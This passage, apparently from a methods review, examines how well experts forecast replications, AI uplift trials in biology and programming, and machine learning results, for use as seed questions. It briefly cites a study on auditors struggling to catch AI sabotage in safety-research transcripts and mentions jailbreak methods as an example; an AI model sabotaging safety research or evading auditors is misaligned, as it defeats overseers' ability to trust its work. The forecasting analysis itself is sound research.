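Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, found that a p-value baseline did as well as a market for these preprints too. They also describe a study of 233 people without professional training, who classified 59% of findings correctly from a short description and 67% when they were also told how strong the statistical evidence was.

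Forecasts are much worse when the original evidence is missing. Viganola and colleagues studied forecasts for Next Generation Social Science (NGS2), another DARPA programme. Its experiments were new tests of existing theories, in which groups of volunteers played an online game under different kinds of competition and uncertainty. Thirty-nine people, nearly all academics, bet on 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times more likely under it than under a stated alternative. The average market price was 58%, but the data supported only six of the 22. Markets and surveys each got 11 right, while answering "no" every time would have got 16 right. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.31 for market prices and 0.14 for survey averages, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Forecasters' self-rated expertise on the topic was unrelated to their errors.

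The same people also forecast effect sizes, again with little success, partly because the market's contracts covered only effects from −1 to +1 standard deviations. Three of the 22 effects fell outside that range, one of them at 2.57.

Viganola and colleagues offer several explanations without settling on one. There were few hypotheses and few traders, forecasters may have found the statistical criterion unfamiliar, and they had no original p-value to go by. The shortage of traders is not very convincing, because the markets in the psychology project had only 45 to 47 traders each and were right 70% of the time. The small number of hypotheses is a better reason for caution, especially as prices averaged over the second half of trading had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes. But the missing p-value fits best with what else is known about these forecasts.

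Marcoci and colleagues cite a survey of experts about five mouse experiments in cancer biology, none of which replicated. The experts had written papers similar to the originals and had 4,546 citations each on average. They correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases. Five experiments that all failed to replicate are a small sample, but the result is another reason not to weight experts by reputation.

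### Do quizzes or track records beat equal weights?

To test replication items as seeds, an analyst would score people on some replications, weight them by their scores and see whether the weighted forecast beats the plain average on other replications. None of the comparisons from these projects does quite this. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the number of seeds required. Scoring experts on probabilities takes many more seeds than scoring them on ranges, and experts get tired, so analysts who ask for probabilities often leave seeds out.

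Suppose forecaster E gives 75% to findings that replicate three times in four and 25% to findings that fail three times in four, which makes E about as accurate as the pooled markets. Forecaster F knows nothing and always says 50%. E has the better Brier score only 78% of the time after 10 items, 90% after 20, and about 95% after 40. Real experts on a panel differ from each other much less than E and F do, so telling them apart would take more items.

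Hanea and colleagues, of the repliCATS project, therefore looked for stand-ins for past accuracy. They weighted people by, among other things, the reasoning they gave, their willingness to change their minds, the width of their ranges and their prior knowledge. They describe the measure of prior knowledge as the closest thing they had to seed data, because it works like seed questions from an adjacent field. Most of their weighting methods did better than the simple average or the median, but most also performed very similarly to one another. This mildly supports unequal weights in general, but gives little evidence about whether they should be based on knowledge scores.

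Gordon and colleagues gave more weight to people whose answers varied a lot from one finding to the next, on the theory that such people can tell strong findings from weak ones. This cut the average error of the survey forecast from 0.422 to 0.407. But counting each probability as an equally weighted "yes" or "no" vote cut it to 0.39. The weighting may therefore have helped by correcting an average that was too close to 50%, rather than by identifying better judges.

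In the COVID-19 study, one combination used only the five forecasters with the best surrogate scores, which estimate a person's accuracy from other people's answers, without the outcomes. It classified 76% of claims correctly, against 72% for the average of all forecasters, a difference of one claim out of 29. But its correlation with the outcomes was lower, at 0.41 against 0.49.

So the replication literature does not show that performance weights beat equal ones, and the question hasn't been tested properly. Gordon and colleagues have published the individual survey answers together with the outcomes, so a researcher could compute weights from half the findings and test them on the other half.

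### Scepticism as a skill

A high score on replication items mostly shows that a person knows how often published findings fail and can recognise weak evidence. Some AI target questions require the same abilities. For example, an expert estimating how much a chatbot would help a would-be attacker should discount the main evidence if it is a single published trial with a small sample. Effects in SCORE's replications were less than half as large as in the original papers (a correlation of 0.10 against 0.25), so a habit of discounting would have helped forecasters. An analyst could test for this habit directly by asking for a range for the new effect as a percentage of the original, which is also a quantity suited to Cooke's method.

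Most AI target questions, though, are about systems and situations that no one has studied, so they resemble the NGS2 hypotheses more than replications. Skill at judging p-values doesn't help with such questions. Knowing the usual failure rate may not help either, because the rate can differ between fields. In an open contest for computer models that forecast replications, entrants in the last round had seen the results of earlier rounds, but the new claims came from research on health behaviour. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the earlier results may have anchored entrants' forecasts to a replication rate about ten percentage points above the actual one. The rate for AI research could differ even more.

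Replications of machine learning papers would be closer to the target questions, but no one appears to have run a replication market or survey on them, although researchers have proposed it. Anyone who runs one will have to decide what counts as replication. The Center for Open Science separates reproducibility (the same analysis of the same data), robustness (a different reasonable analysis of the same data) and replicability (the same question with new data). For a machine learning paper, these might mean rerunning the released code, changing the training settings, and trying the method on a different dataset. The Center for Open Science reports that the three measures were only modestly correlated across SCORE, so an expert who can predict which code will run again may be no better than others at predicting which methods will work on the next model.

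## Forecasts of randomized trials of AI assistance

Forecasting replications tests how well people judge published evidence, mostly about human behaviour. An uplift trial is closer to what a panel on AI risk has to judge, because its result depends on both the AI system and the people using it. Researchers have collected forecasts for two such trials, one on whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology and one on whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. In both, forecasters expected AI to help a good deal, but the main result showed no benefit.

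### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the first trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial was prompted by the worry that chatbots could give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. By early 2025, one language model outscored 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post that an author of the trial wrote for METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether such a model would help beginners do laboratory work.

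In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 people could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

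The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models cut success by three quarters or that they more than doubled it.

Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favorable to the models. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of participants with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of those without. The success rates with and without models were 18% and 12% for virus production, and 16% and 18% for DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that models made success on a typical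 task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was running, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they could know the result. This is the closest existing case of researchers scoring experts on a pending AI safety experiment. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the group medians for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these medians.

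| | Internet only | With language models | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts (30) | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% | – | – |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Assumptions used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

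The trial was too small to measure the effect of the models precisely, but it was large enough to show that most forecasts for the model group were too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to succeed, and a result of four would have been almost impossible. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, about 12 would have been expected to succeed, and four or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial is weaker evidence against the panel's 12% forecast for the internet group, because at that rate five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur about 9% of the time.

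The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from both groups' success rates, but the ratio between their two medians was the closest to the actual ratio. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio. As with the experiments on effort, people can misjudge how well participants will do in general and still have a fair idea of how much difference a treatment makes. If the target question is how many times more likely a beginner is to succeed with AI, a seed question about that ratio tests the relevant judgement more directly than one about either group's success rate.

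Parry and colleagues are cautious about the differences between groups of forecasters. A t-test comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the model arm and 0.179 for the internet arm. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave 0.239 and 0.727. T-tests compare means, so a few very high forecasts can hide a difference between medians. The institute therefore also repeatedly resampled its respondents and recalculated the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both arms, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This supports the ordering but falls well short of the usual standard of proof.

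### Ranking the forecasters with S-scores

To find the most accurate individuals, Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 people on 12 questions with known answers, using the S-score. The S-score, also called pinball loss, rates a forecast that consists of quantiles. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, give the formula. For a quantile level α, a stated value q and a true answer x,

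S = α × max(x − q, 0) + (1 − α) × max(q − x, 0)

The analyst calculates S for each quantile and averages the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better.

Suppose three forecasters give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the success rate of the model group, and the result is 5%.

| Forecaster | Quantiles | Loss at each quantile | S-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2%, 6%, 12% | 0.75, 0.5, 1.75 | 1.0 |
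| H | 10%, 16%, 25% | 3.75, 5.5, 5 | 4.75 |
| J | 25%, 40%, 55% | 15, 17.5, 12.5 | 15 |

At the 25% quantile, each point of overshoot is penalized three times as much as a point of undershoot, so a forecaster minimizes their expected loss by naming the value that they think the answer has a one-in-four chance of falling below. More generally, if q is the forecast for the α quantile, the expected loss changes with q at the rate F(q) − α, where F(q) is the forecaster's own probability that the answer is below q. The expected loss is lowest where F(q) = α, which is the quantile the forecaster actually believes.

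An S-score is in the units of its question, so an analyst can't sensibly average an error of five percentage points with an error of five days. In a different forecasting experiment, Karvetski and colleagues handled this by ranking people within each question, from 0 for the least accurate to 1 for the most accurate, and averaging the ranks. Ranks only compare people with one another, so they can't show an error that the whole panel shares.

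The S-score grows with the distance between the forecast and the truth, so a miss of thirty points raises it far more than a miss of one. Statistical accuracy only counts the answers in each bin. The S-score also gives a usable result for a single question.

The top fifth of the panel consisted of 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 panelists would include about three virologists on average, and none only about 1.5% of the time. The virologists' poor performance is therefore probably more than luck, but all 12 questions were about a single trial, so they provide much less information than 12 independent questions would.

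### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

The target question in the survey was the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the 15 people who had forecast the trial best.

Relying on the top fifth alone would therefore have lowered the panel's answer by two fifths, which is small next to the disagreement within either group. The middle half of the panel gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the middle half of the top fifth gave answers from 0.01% to 0.725%. With answers so spread out, the median of 15 people could easily shift by a factor of two if the institute had recruited 15 others of equal skill. Parry and colleagues also say that the 20% cutoff was arbitrary,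 though they tried others.

Weighting might still make a difference to such estimates, because no one computed performance weights and tested them on other questions. The result also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Dropping three or four people with very high estimates could change an average of probabilities a lot but a median hardly at all, because a median ignores how extreme the highest forecasts are. Knowing how beginners will do in a laboratory may have little to do with the risk of an outbreak, which also depends on how often laboratories have accidents and how many people want to cause harm.

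An earlier tournament found the same thing more broadly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 superforecasters and domain experts who answered questions about threats to humanity in 2022. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none were statistically significant. When accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of views, weighting them by accuracy will on average leave the median unchanged but make it noisier, because it relies on fewer people. Such weighting therefore gives little evidence about which long-term view is right.

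### The follow-up survey

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median of the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The overall shift was small but in the expected direction, and the most accurate forecasters probably shared in it because even they had been too optimistic about the models.

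The range of estimates also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues suggest that learning the result increased consensus, but the respondents also saw each other's forecasts before the second survey. People often move towards a group's view when they see it, so the convergence is not good evidence of the effect of the trial result alone.

The survey also linked the trial to the target without requiring weights. Respondents estimated the outbreak risk for several results of a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the model group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, it was 1.3%. These answers record how much each expert thinks a trial matters before anyone knows the result, and an analyst can later check whether the experts changed their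 estimates as they had said they would.

Respondents also forecast the results of future repeats. The median forecast for the model group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only five successes would give a rate in that range. The forecasts had converged on a narrow range, although chance alone could easily shift the result by several points.

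### Programmers with AI tools

METR's own trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), had 16 experienced software developers list real tasks on large public software projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed.

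The developers had expected the opposite. Before the coin flip, they estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and their estimates implied that AI would cut the time by 24%. After the study, in which they had worked both with and without AI for several months, they still thought AI had cut the time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the result. They gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. The median economist expected AI to cut the time by 37.5%, and the median machine learning expert by 33.3%. (The better-known figures of 39% and 38% are means.) The least optimistic machine learning expert expected no change, while the most pessimistic economist expected tasks to take 82% longer. The two groups were about equally wrong, even though machine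 learning experts build and study such tools.

Each expert gave a best guess of the time without AI divided by the time with AI, and METR offered to pay $50 × (1 − squared error), with a minimum of zero. (About a third of the experts could earn up to $100.) A 19% slowdown corresponds to a ratio of about 0.84. An expert who answered 1.5 would have earned about $28, and one who answered 2 would have earned nothing. Becker and colleagues point out that the minimum makes the rule improper, meaning an expert can sometimes expect to earn more by reporting something other than their true belief. Because each expert gave a single guess, the forecasts show who was closest, but they don't show how well the experts judged their own uncertainty.

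The developers were much better at forecasting how tasks would compare with one another. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them. They could tell which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated its benefit on nearly all of them.

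### Why the later data are unreliable

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published an update explaining why the results are an unreliable measure of the real effect of AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

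These choices removed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else meanwhile, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

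According to the raw estimates in METR's update (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the outside analyst TFD (2026), found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected large savings. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its raw estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how large it is.

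The first trial's result is still valid as a seed, but only for the developers and tools it covered. The question "How much does AI speed up programmers?" had no single answer in 2025. A usable seed question would ask how much AI tools available from February to June 2025 changed the time that experienced open-source developers needed for tasks on projects they knew well. An expert who predicted a slowdown in that trial may have understood well how developers work, or may just have had a low opinion of AI in general. The second kind of expert would be a poor guide to the models available a year later.

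The meaning of a trial's result can change while the trial is running. Participants in Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. METR's second experiment shows that a repeat with the same design can also end up studying different people, because the technology has changed who is willing to take part.

Uplift can depend heavily on the choice of task, even when the models are similar. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based problems. The models were mostly from the same mid-2025 generation as those in Active Site's study. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). An expert who had forecast a fourfold uplift for "novices doing biology" would have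 been right about this study and badly wrong about Active Site's. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers to written and coding problems, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could complete hands-on tasks.

### Why forecasters expected more help

The evidence available to forecasters in 2025 came mostly from tests of the models themselves or from short, artificial tasks. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI tools cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. The median forecasts of both groups of experts fall between those figures, so the experts may have started from the published results and adjusted little for the different setting. In one of those experiments, developers wrote a basic web server, a task that appears many times in AI models' training data. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects with more than a million lines of code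 on average and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

People also didn't use the models to their full potential. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, though pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and such mistakes are hard for beginners to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so it is unclear whether more effort would have helped. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often did better than novices using them.

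Forecasters also had to estimate the chance of completing three tasks in a row, which magnifies any error about the single tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, the panel's median forecasts of 12% and 27% would correspond to success rates of about 49% and 65% per task, so modest help on each task would more than double the chance of completing all three. In fact, the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Over half of all participants managed cell culture, which the planners had expected to be harder, but fewer than one in five managed either of the others. Seed questions about single tasks would have shown which ones each expert had misjudged.

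The virologists overestimated most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn techniques that they now use every day, although nobody has tested this explanation. They may also have pictured their own students, who have someone to ask for help. Superforecasters, who lacked this experience, may have started from the general observation that beginners usually fail at difficult things.

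Hong and colleagues compare the forecasts to the overestimates in social science. But the usual correction, halving the forecast, would only have reduced the panel's expected gap from 15 percentage points to 7.5, and the trial found no gain.

Some of the forecasters' optimism may be justified outside the trials. According to the post for METR about the Active Site trial, the trial's conditions might understate what the models can do in practice, since people may need months to learn to use them well and other developers need time to build tools around them. An expert who expected large gains for a motivated person with a year to spare could have been right about that and wrong about the trial. Seed questions about such a trial score experts on how well they predict what paid volunteers will do in eight weeks, so an analyst who wants to know what a determined attacker could do has to decide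 how much the difference matters.

### How much two trials can tell

Both trials took place in 2025, tested models from about the same period, and became well known partly because their results were surprising. If panels were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the help from AI, two panels would both overestimate it a quarter of the time. The social science evidence strengthens the case for a general bias toward overestimation, but that case doesn't extend to every forecast about AI, since experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

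The trials also do not show that superforecasters judge AI uplift better than specialists. Their median forecasts were lower than the specialists', which is an advantage whenever the outcome is low, whatever the reason. A trial with a large effect could have reversed the ranking. Parry and colleagues say they "cannot draw definitive conclusions from a single, somewhat noisy result". Distinguishing insight from a habit of forecasting low requires a mixture of trials, including some in which AI helped a great deal.

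Such a mixture will take time to collect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the post for METR proposes running trials of this depth about twice a year at first. At that rate, ten trials would take five years, and by the end the earliest results would be about models few people still used. A panel that needs ten seeds within a few months can include at most one or two uplift trials. The rest have to come from experiments on the models themselves, which need no volunteers and usually finish sooner.

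## Machine learning researchers' predictions of research results

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received 9,034 papers in 2021 alone, so an analyst could easily find experiments to use as seed questions. But a seed question is only useful if some experts can answer it better than others. In the most direct test so far, researchers who study language models predicted results no better than chance.

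### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built their test from papers at leading AI conferences. Each item describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to answer requests it should refuse). The task is to predict which idea worked better. Both ideas were tested in the same paper, since papers differ in their settings and data. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

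A language model extracted the pairs and summarized each idea without its results. Students then checked the test items against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong answers they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older pairs for training.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs of ideas on five topics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic. The researchers chose an idea from each pair and explained their choice in writing, which took about nine minutes per pair. Each received $50 for finishing their topic.

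| Forecaster | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 NLP pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 NLP pairs | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | All 1,585 test pairs | 77% |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |

The system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on the 6,000 older pairs, with a program that searched for related papers and summarized them. It could retrieve only papers from before June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and at least one idea in every test pair was newer.

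The experts' vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right on 29. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 35% to 63% for the experts' vote and about 50% to 77% for the system, so the system's lead could be partly luck.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full test set, which Wen and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. But they showed each pair to the model twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the two choices disagreed. Random guessing each time would score 25% under this rule, so 52% may reflect some skill.

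Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system was relying on superficial features. Its accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won, and it held up when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They then had a language model suggest other features the system might favour, such as heavier mathematics, and kept 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. They conclude that the system is generally robust, but the 13-point gap suggests that it relies on such features to some extent, which they say they can't rule out.

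The unpublished pairs came from an earlier study in which researchers implemented 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half written by an AI agent. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Published papers mostly report methods that worked, so accuracy might drop on ideas not selected for success. But the unpublished ideas were also about NLP, and the system did no better on the published NLP pairs. No human experts forecast the results of the unpublished pairs.

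### Would such items work as seeds?

If every expert has an even chance on every item, the correlation r in the Spearman–Brown formula is zero, and no number of items will separate good experts from bad ones. But an average near 50% doesn't prove that every expert was guessing, since some might have been right 65% of the time and others only 35%. The experts answered nine items each on average, which is too few to tell. On nine pairs, an expert who is right 65% of the time would beat a pure guesser only 66% of the time, tie 15% of the time and lose 19% of the time. Raising the chance of beating the guesser to 90% would take about 40 pairs.

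The best experts' score, 60%, is more informative. Wen and colleagues chose the best of five experts on each topic after seeing the answers, so luck could raise this score. If all five had been flipping coins, the best of them would have scored about 69% on average. The experts' answers overlapped more than coin flips would, which lowers the expected score somewhat, but there is no sign that any expert stood out.

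A mismatch between the experts and the ideas doesn't explain much either. Of the 25 experts, 68% had published on their assigned topic and the rest had read widely about it. Wen and colleagues matched experts to ideas only by topic, though, so someone who has published on reasoning in language models may know little about the two methods in a given pair. They also excluded three answers from experts who had already read about both ideas.

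A more likely cause is that the experts shared wrong instincts. They agreed with the majority 75% of the time, while five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. So the experts had something in common, but it led them to the wrong idea as often as the right one. Wen and colleagues report that the experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one.

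The 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard, since the system did worse on them than on the full set. The experts earned nothing extra for being right. The study is good evidence against using this kind of item, in this format, to weight the experts on a small panel. It is much weaker evidence that machine learning researchers can't forecast experiments, because it didn't record how sure they were or how large they expected the difference to be.

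### Forecasting whether a paper will be accepted

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that NeurIPS opened four days after its 2021 submission deadline. The organizers asked every author for the chance, from 0 to 100, that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the past four years. They received 9,907 answers covering 6,278 papers.

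The median predicted chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. Predictions up to 35% matched acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, higher predictions did not correspond to higher acceptance rates.

More experienced authors predicted only slightly better, and the difference could be chance. Rastogi and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.33 for authors whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewing and 0.36 for those it had invited as reviewers. Both groups did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Always answering 21%, the figure given in the question, would have scored about 0.19.

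Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time.

Acceptance is a convenient seed because it resolves on a known date about four months after submission and there are thousands of cases. It is also a real research outcome, but it depends on the opinions of a few reviewers, who also care about novelty and presentation, so forecasting it tests knowledge of reviewers more than knowledge of how models behave. It is also very noisy. The conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, then each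 rejected nearly half of those the other accepted. Even a perfect judge of quality would often predict acceptance wrongly.

Authors were also forecasting their own work, and Rastogi and colleagues note that some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers. The survey's main lesson for an analyst is therefore that experts should not answer seed questions about their own studies, even if they don't yet know the result.

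### Neuroscientists and product testers

Neuroscientists did better when choosing between two results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) created a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker must pick the real version.

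The 171 neuroscientists who passed the screening checks chose correctly 63.4% of the time, and language models averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of each version, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice. Accuracy dropped a lot when they showed the models only the altered sentences, so the models were also using the background and methods, and weren't relying only on awkward wording.

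Wen and colleagues consider this an easier task than theirs, because the two versions share most of their text and differ only in the findings. The neuroscientists' 63.4% accuracy shows at least that a choice item can draw on real knowledge. Specialization added little, as in the social science forecasts. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item. Confidence was more useful, since neuroscientists who felt surer were more often right. But they reported it on a slider from "lower" to "higher", which doesn't give a probability that can be scored.

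Companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a web page to different users and see which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that experts predicted the results of such tests correctly 48.5% of the time. Their most confident answers were little better, at 49.3%, and a majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 tests right. This closely resembles the NLP result. Experts do worst where many plausible changes make little difference, as is the case in much machine learning research.

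### Forecasts of machine learning results in 2026

Most 2026 work tests AI models as forecasters, but *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also tests researchers. For each of six experiments, three or four researchers, including the one running the study, predicted the main results. They did poorly, as did ten AI models.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested numerical forecasts. Language models proposed 288 changes to programs that solve small prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs, and five models forecast the score after each change. The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts explained about half of the variance in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). The task differs from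 Wen and colleagues' pairs, but the result suggests that untuned models have become useful forecasters, which increases the risk that experts will consult one instead of using their own judgement.

Bansal and colleagues say that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a move of about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster's predictions are less extreme than the most extreme outcomes, because nobody can foresee everything that produces them. An analyst instead needs to know how large the change was, on average, for a given forecast. Dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line gives this ratio, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, and the analyst should shrink its forecasts by about a fifth. The same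 calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. If people vary as much, ten seed questions from one area of machine learning would be a poor measure of an expert's skill in other areas.

Some of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier scores in the same project, and divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores. Always predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.56. Jaffe and Sherburn also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a forecaster who knew the true average score would have an error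 of at least 0.21. They recruited 24 human experts to design experiments for the same project but did not measure how well they forecast results.

For a seed question, it is useful to know how well a trivial rule predicts the result and how much the result varies between runs. If the rule does nearly as well as the experts, the question doesn't test their judgement. If the result would change noticeably on a second run, a wrong forecast may only be bad luck, and the analyst should ask experts to predict the average of several runs instead.

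Two studies collected ranges, but only from models. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek models for a best guess and an 80% range for the effect of planned changes to small machine learning systems. On 24 prediction tasks, the ranges contained the result only 51% of the time. When the model also received a written explanation of why the change should work, its ranges were 21% wider but contained the result only 49% of the time.

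Ning and colleagues scored each range with the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the range. If a benchmark result is 82, a range of 70 to 80 scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30. A range of 60 to 90 also scores 30, so missing by two points raises the score as much as tripling the width.

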